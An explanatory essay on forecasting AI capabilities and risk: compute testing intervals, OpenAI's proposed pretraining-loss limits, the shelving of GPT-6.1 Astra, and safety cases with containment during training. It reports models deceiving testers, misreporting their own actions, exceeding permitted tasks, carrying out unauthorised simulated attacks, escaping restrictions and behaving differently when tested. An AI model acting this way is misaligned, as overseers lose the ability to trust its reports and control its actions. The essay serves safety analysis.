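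Companies have also used compute to decide when to test their models. A 2023 forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describes OpenAI's draft policy of testing for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubled. Anthropic's policy at the time set the interval at a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the shorter interval. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and concludes that a model's risks could therefore change within a threefold increase.

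Suppose a dangerous ability develops between 1.5 and 3 times the compute of the last tested model. A developer who tests at every doubling might see the ability partly developed at 2 times that compute, while one who tests at every fourfold increase would first see it fully developed. The right interval depends on how suddenly abilities appear, which developers can't reliably forecast.

At least at OpenAI, stages of development have since become more important than multiples of compute in deciding when to test a model. OpenAI's revised 2025 framework ties testing largely to the models it plans to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review when a model moves from research to employee use and another when it moves to release.

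### Loss as a proposed limit

In the same month, OpenAI proposed limits based on loss itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-back code. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The essay uses the term log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. It links falling loss to new abilities, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises:

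| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. He writes of the next ones, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. This agreement between OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its harshest critics is strong recent evidence that even the people with the most data cannot yet forecast abilities by forecasting loss.

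The new figures also show that loss can be hard to forecast by date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the research group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. This does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute rather than to dates. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. It may have expected the change, but an outsider who extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong.

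Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. A loss limit would reflect improvements in training methods that a compute limit misses. Developers could also use small runs to estimate whether a planned model would cross it. With a limit of 0.70, a one percent forecast error would be 0.007, about a third of the width of the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities. That is probably accurate enough to be useful. The proposal is one of the few that would use loss forecasts for safety.

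There are good objections to using loss as the main yardstick, and the essay concedes several. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists them: companies use different data, loss does not map directly onto tasks, and step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering loss. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period would then have come from post-training and reasoning, which a limit on pretraining loss would not have caught.

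Companies can compare results if they share data. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then offered a starting point for shared safety standards. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes compared with people.

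### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

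According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to ease off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

Forecasts of pretraining loss could not have detected the problem if it arose in reinforcement learning. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same pretrained base model for further reinforcement learning and future versions. The company therefore seems to believe that the same base model can become either an acceptable or an unacceptable product, and both would have the same pretraining loss.

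This does not prove that the result surprised OpenAI. Jain said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off, so the team may have expected that making the model more persistent would make it less cautious, without knowing by how much. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The case may also be unrepresentative, because models that pass their tests as expected don't make the news. OpenAI has not published a forecast of how honest GPT-6.1 Astra would be, and we can't tell from the outcome alone whether it had one.

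Developers can also learn about a model by testing it. A drug company usually can't tell from a molecule's structure whether it will harm the liver, but it can learn a good deal from trials. Similarly, OpenAI learned about the model's conduct early enough to keep it from customers but, as far as anyone can tell from outside, not early enough to avoid training the model that way.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a liver can't do. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. He is forecasting behaviour, but only the direction in which it will change. Statistical forecasts of rare behaviour are also vulnerable to models recognising tests, because they start from test results.

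OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. The tests did not touch real systems, but they show that behaviour can get worse from one released model to the next even while the loss improves.

### Safety cases before training

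Testing a model only after it is finished comes too late to prevent any harm during training. In 2026 OpenAI's models got past their restrictions during tests and training, and some reached outside systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development. Developers therefore need to know more about how a model behaves before they finish making it.

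On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. An engineer making the case for a nuclear reactor can use the physics of heat to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a pump failed, even before the reactor is switched on.

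Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a model's honesty. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new abilities emerging at each level make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Under its guidelines, developers should review training data and scoring to avoid rewarding cheating, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. They should also contain the model and monitor its actions, with a system that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company later uses or releases a model.

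Containment is useful because it does not require developers to forecast what the model will want. If a model has no route to the internet, the developer does not need to be as certain about what it would do there. OpenAI writes that it relies heavily on security during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of containment. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company restarted frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, after a pause, with additional safeguards.

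Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors to make unprincipled judgements while companies press to continue, so that a safety case becomes a stamp of approval. He also objects that blocking dangerous releases may come too late. The timing objection applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which starts during training, but the first objection applies fully, and OpenAI nearly concedes it by describing safety cases as an aspiration.

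Outside assessors may make the arguments harder to fudge. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to study its models during training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the first claim concerns what training instils, and it covers training that has already happened. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information.
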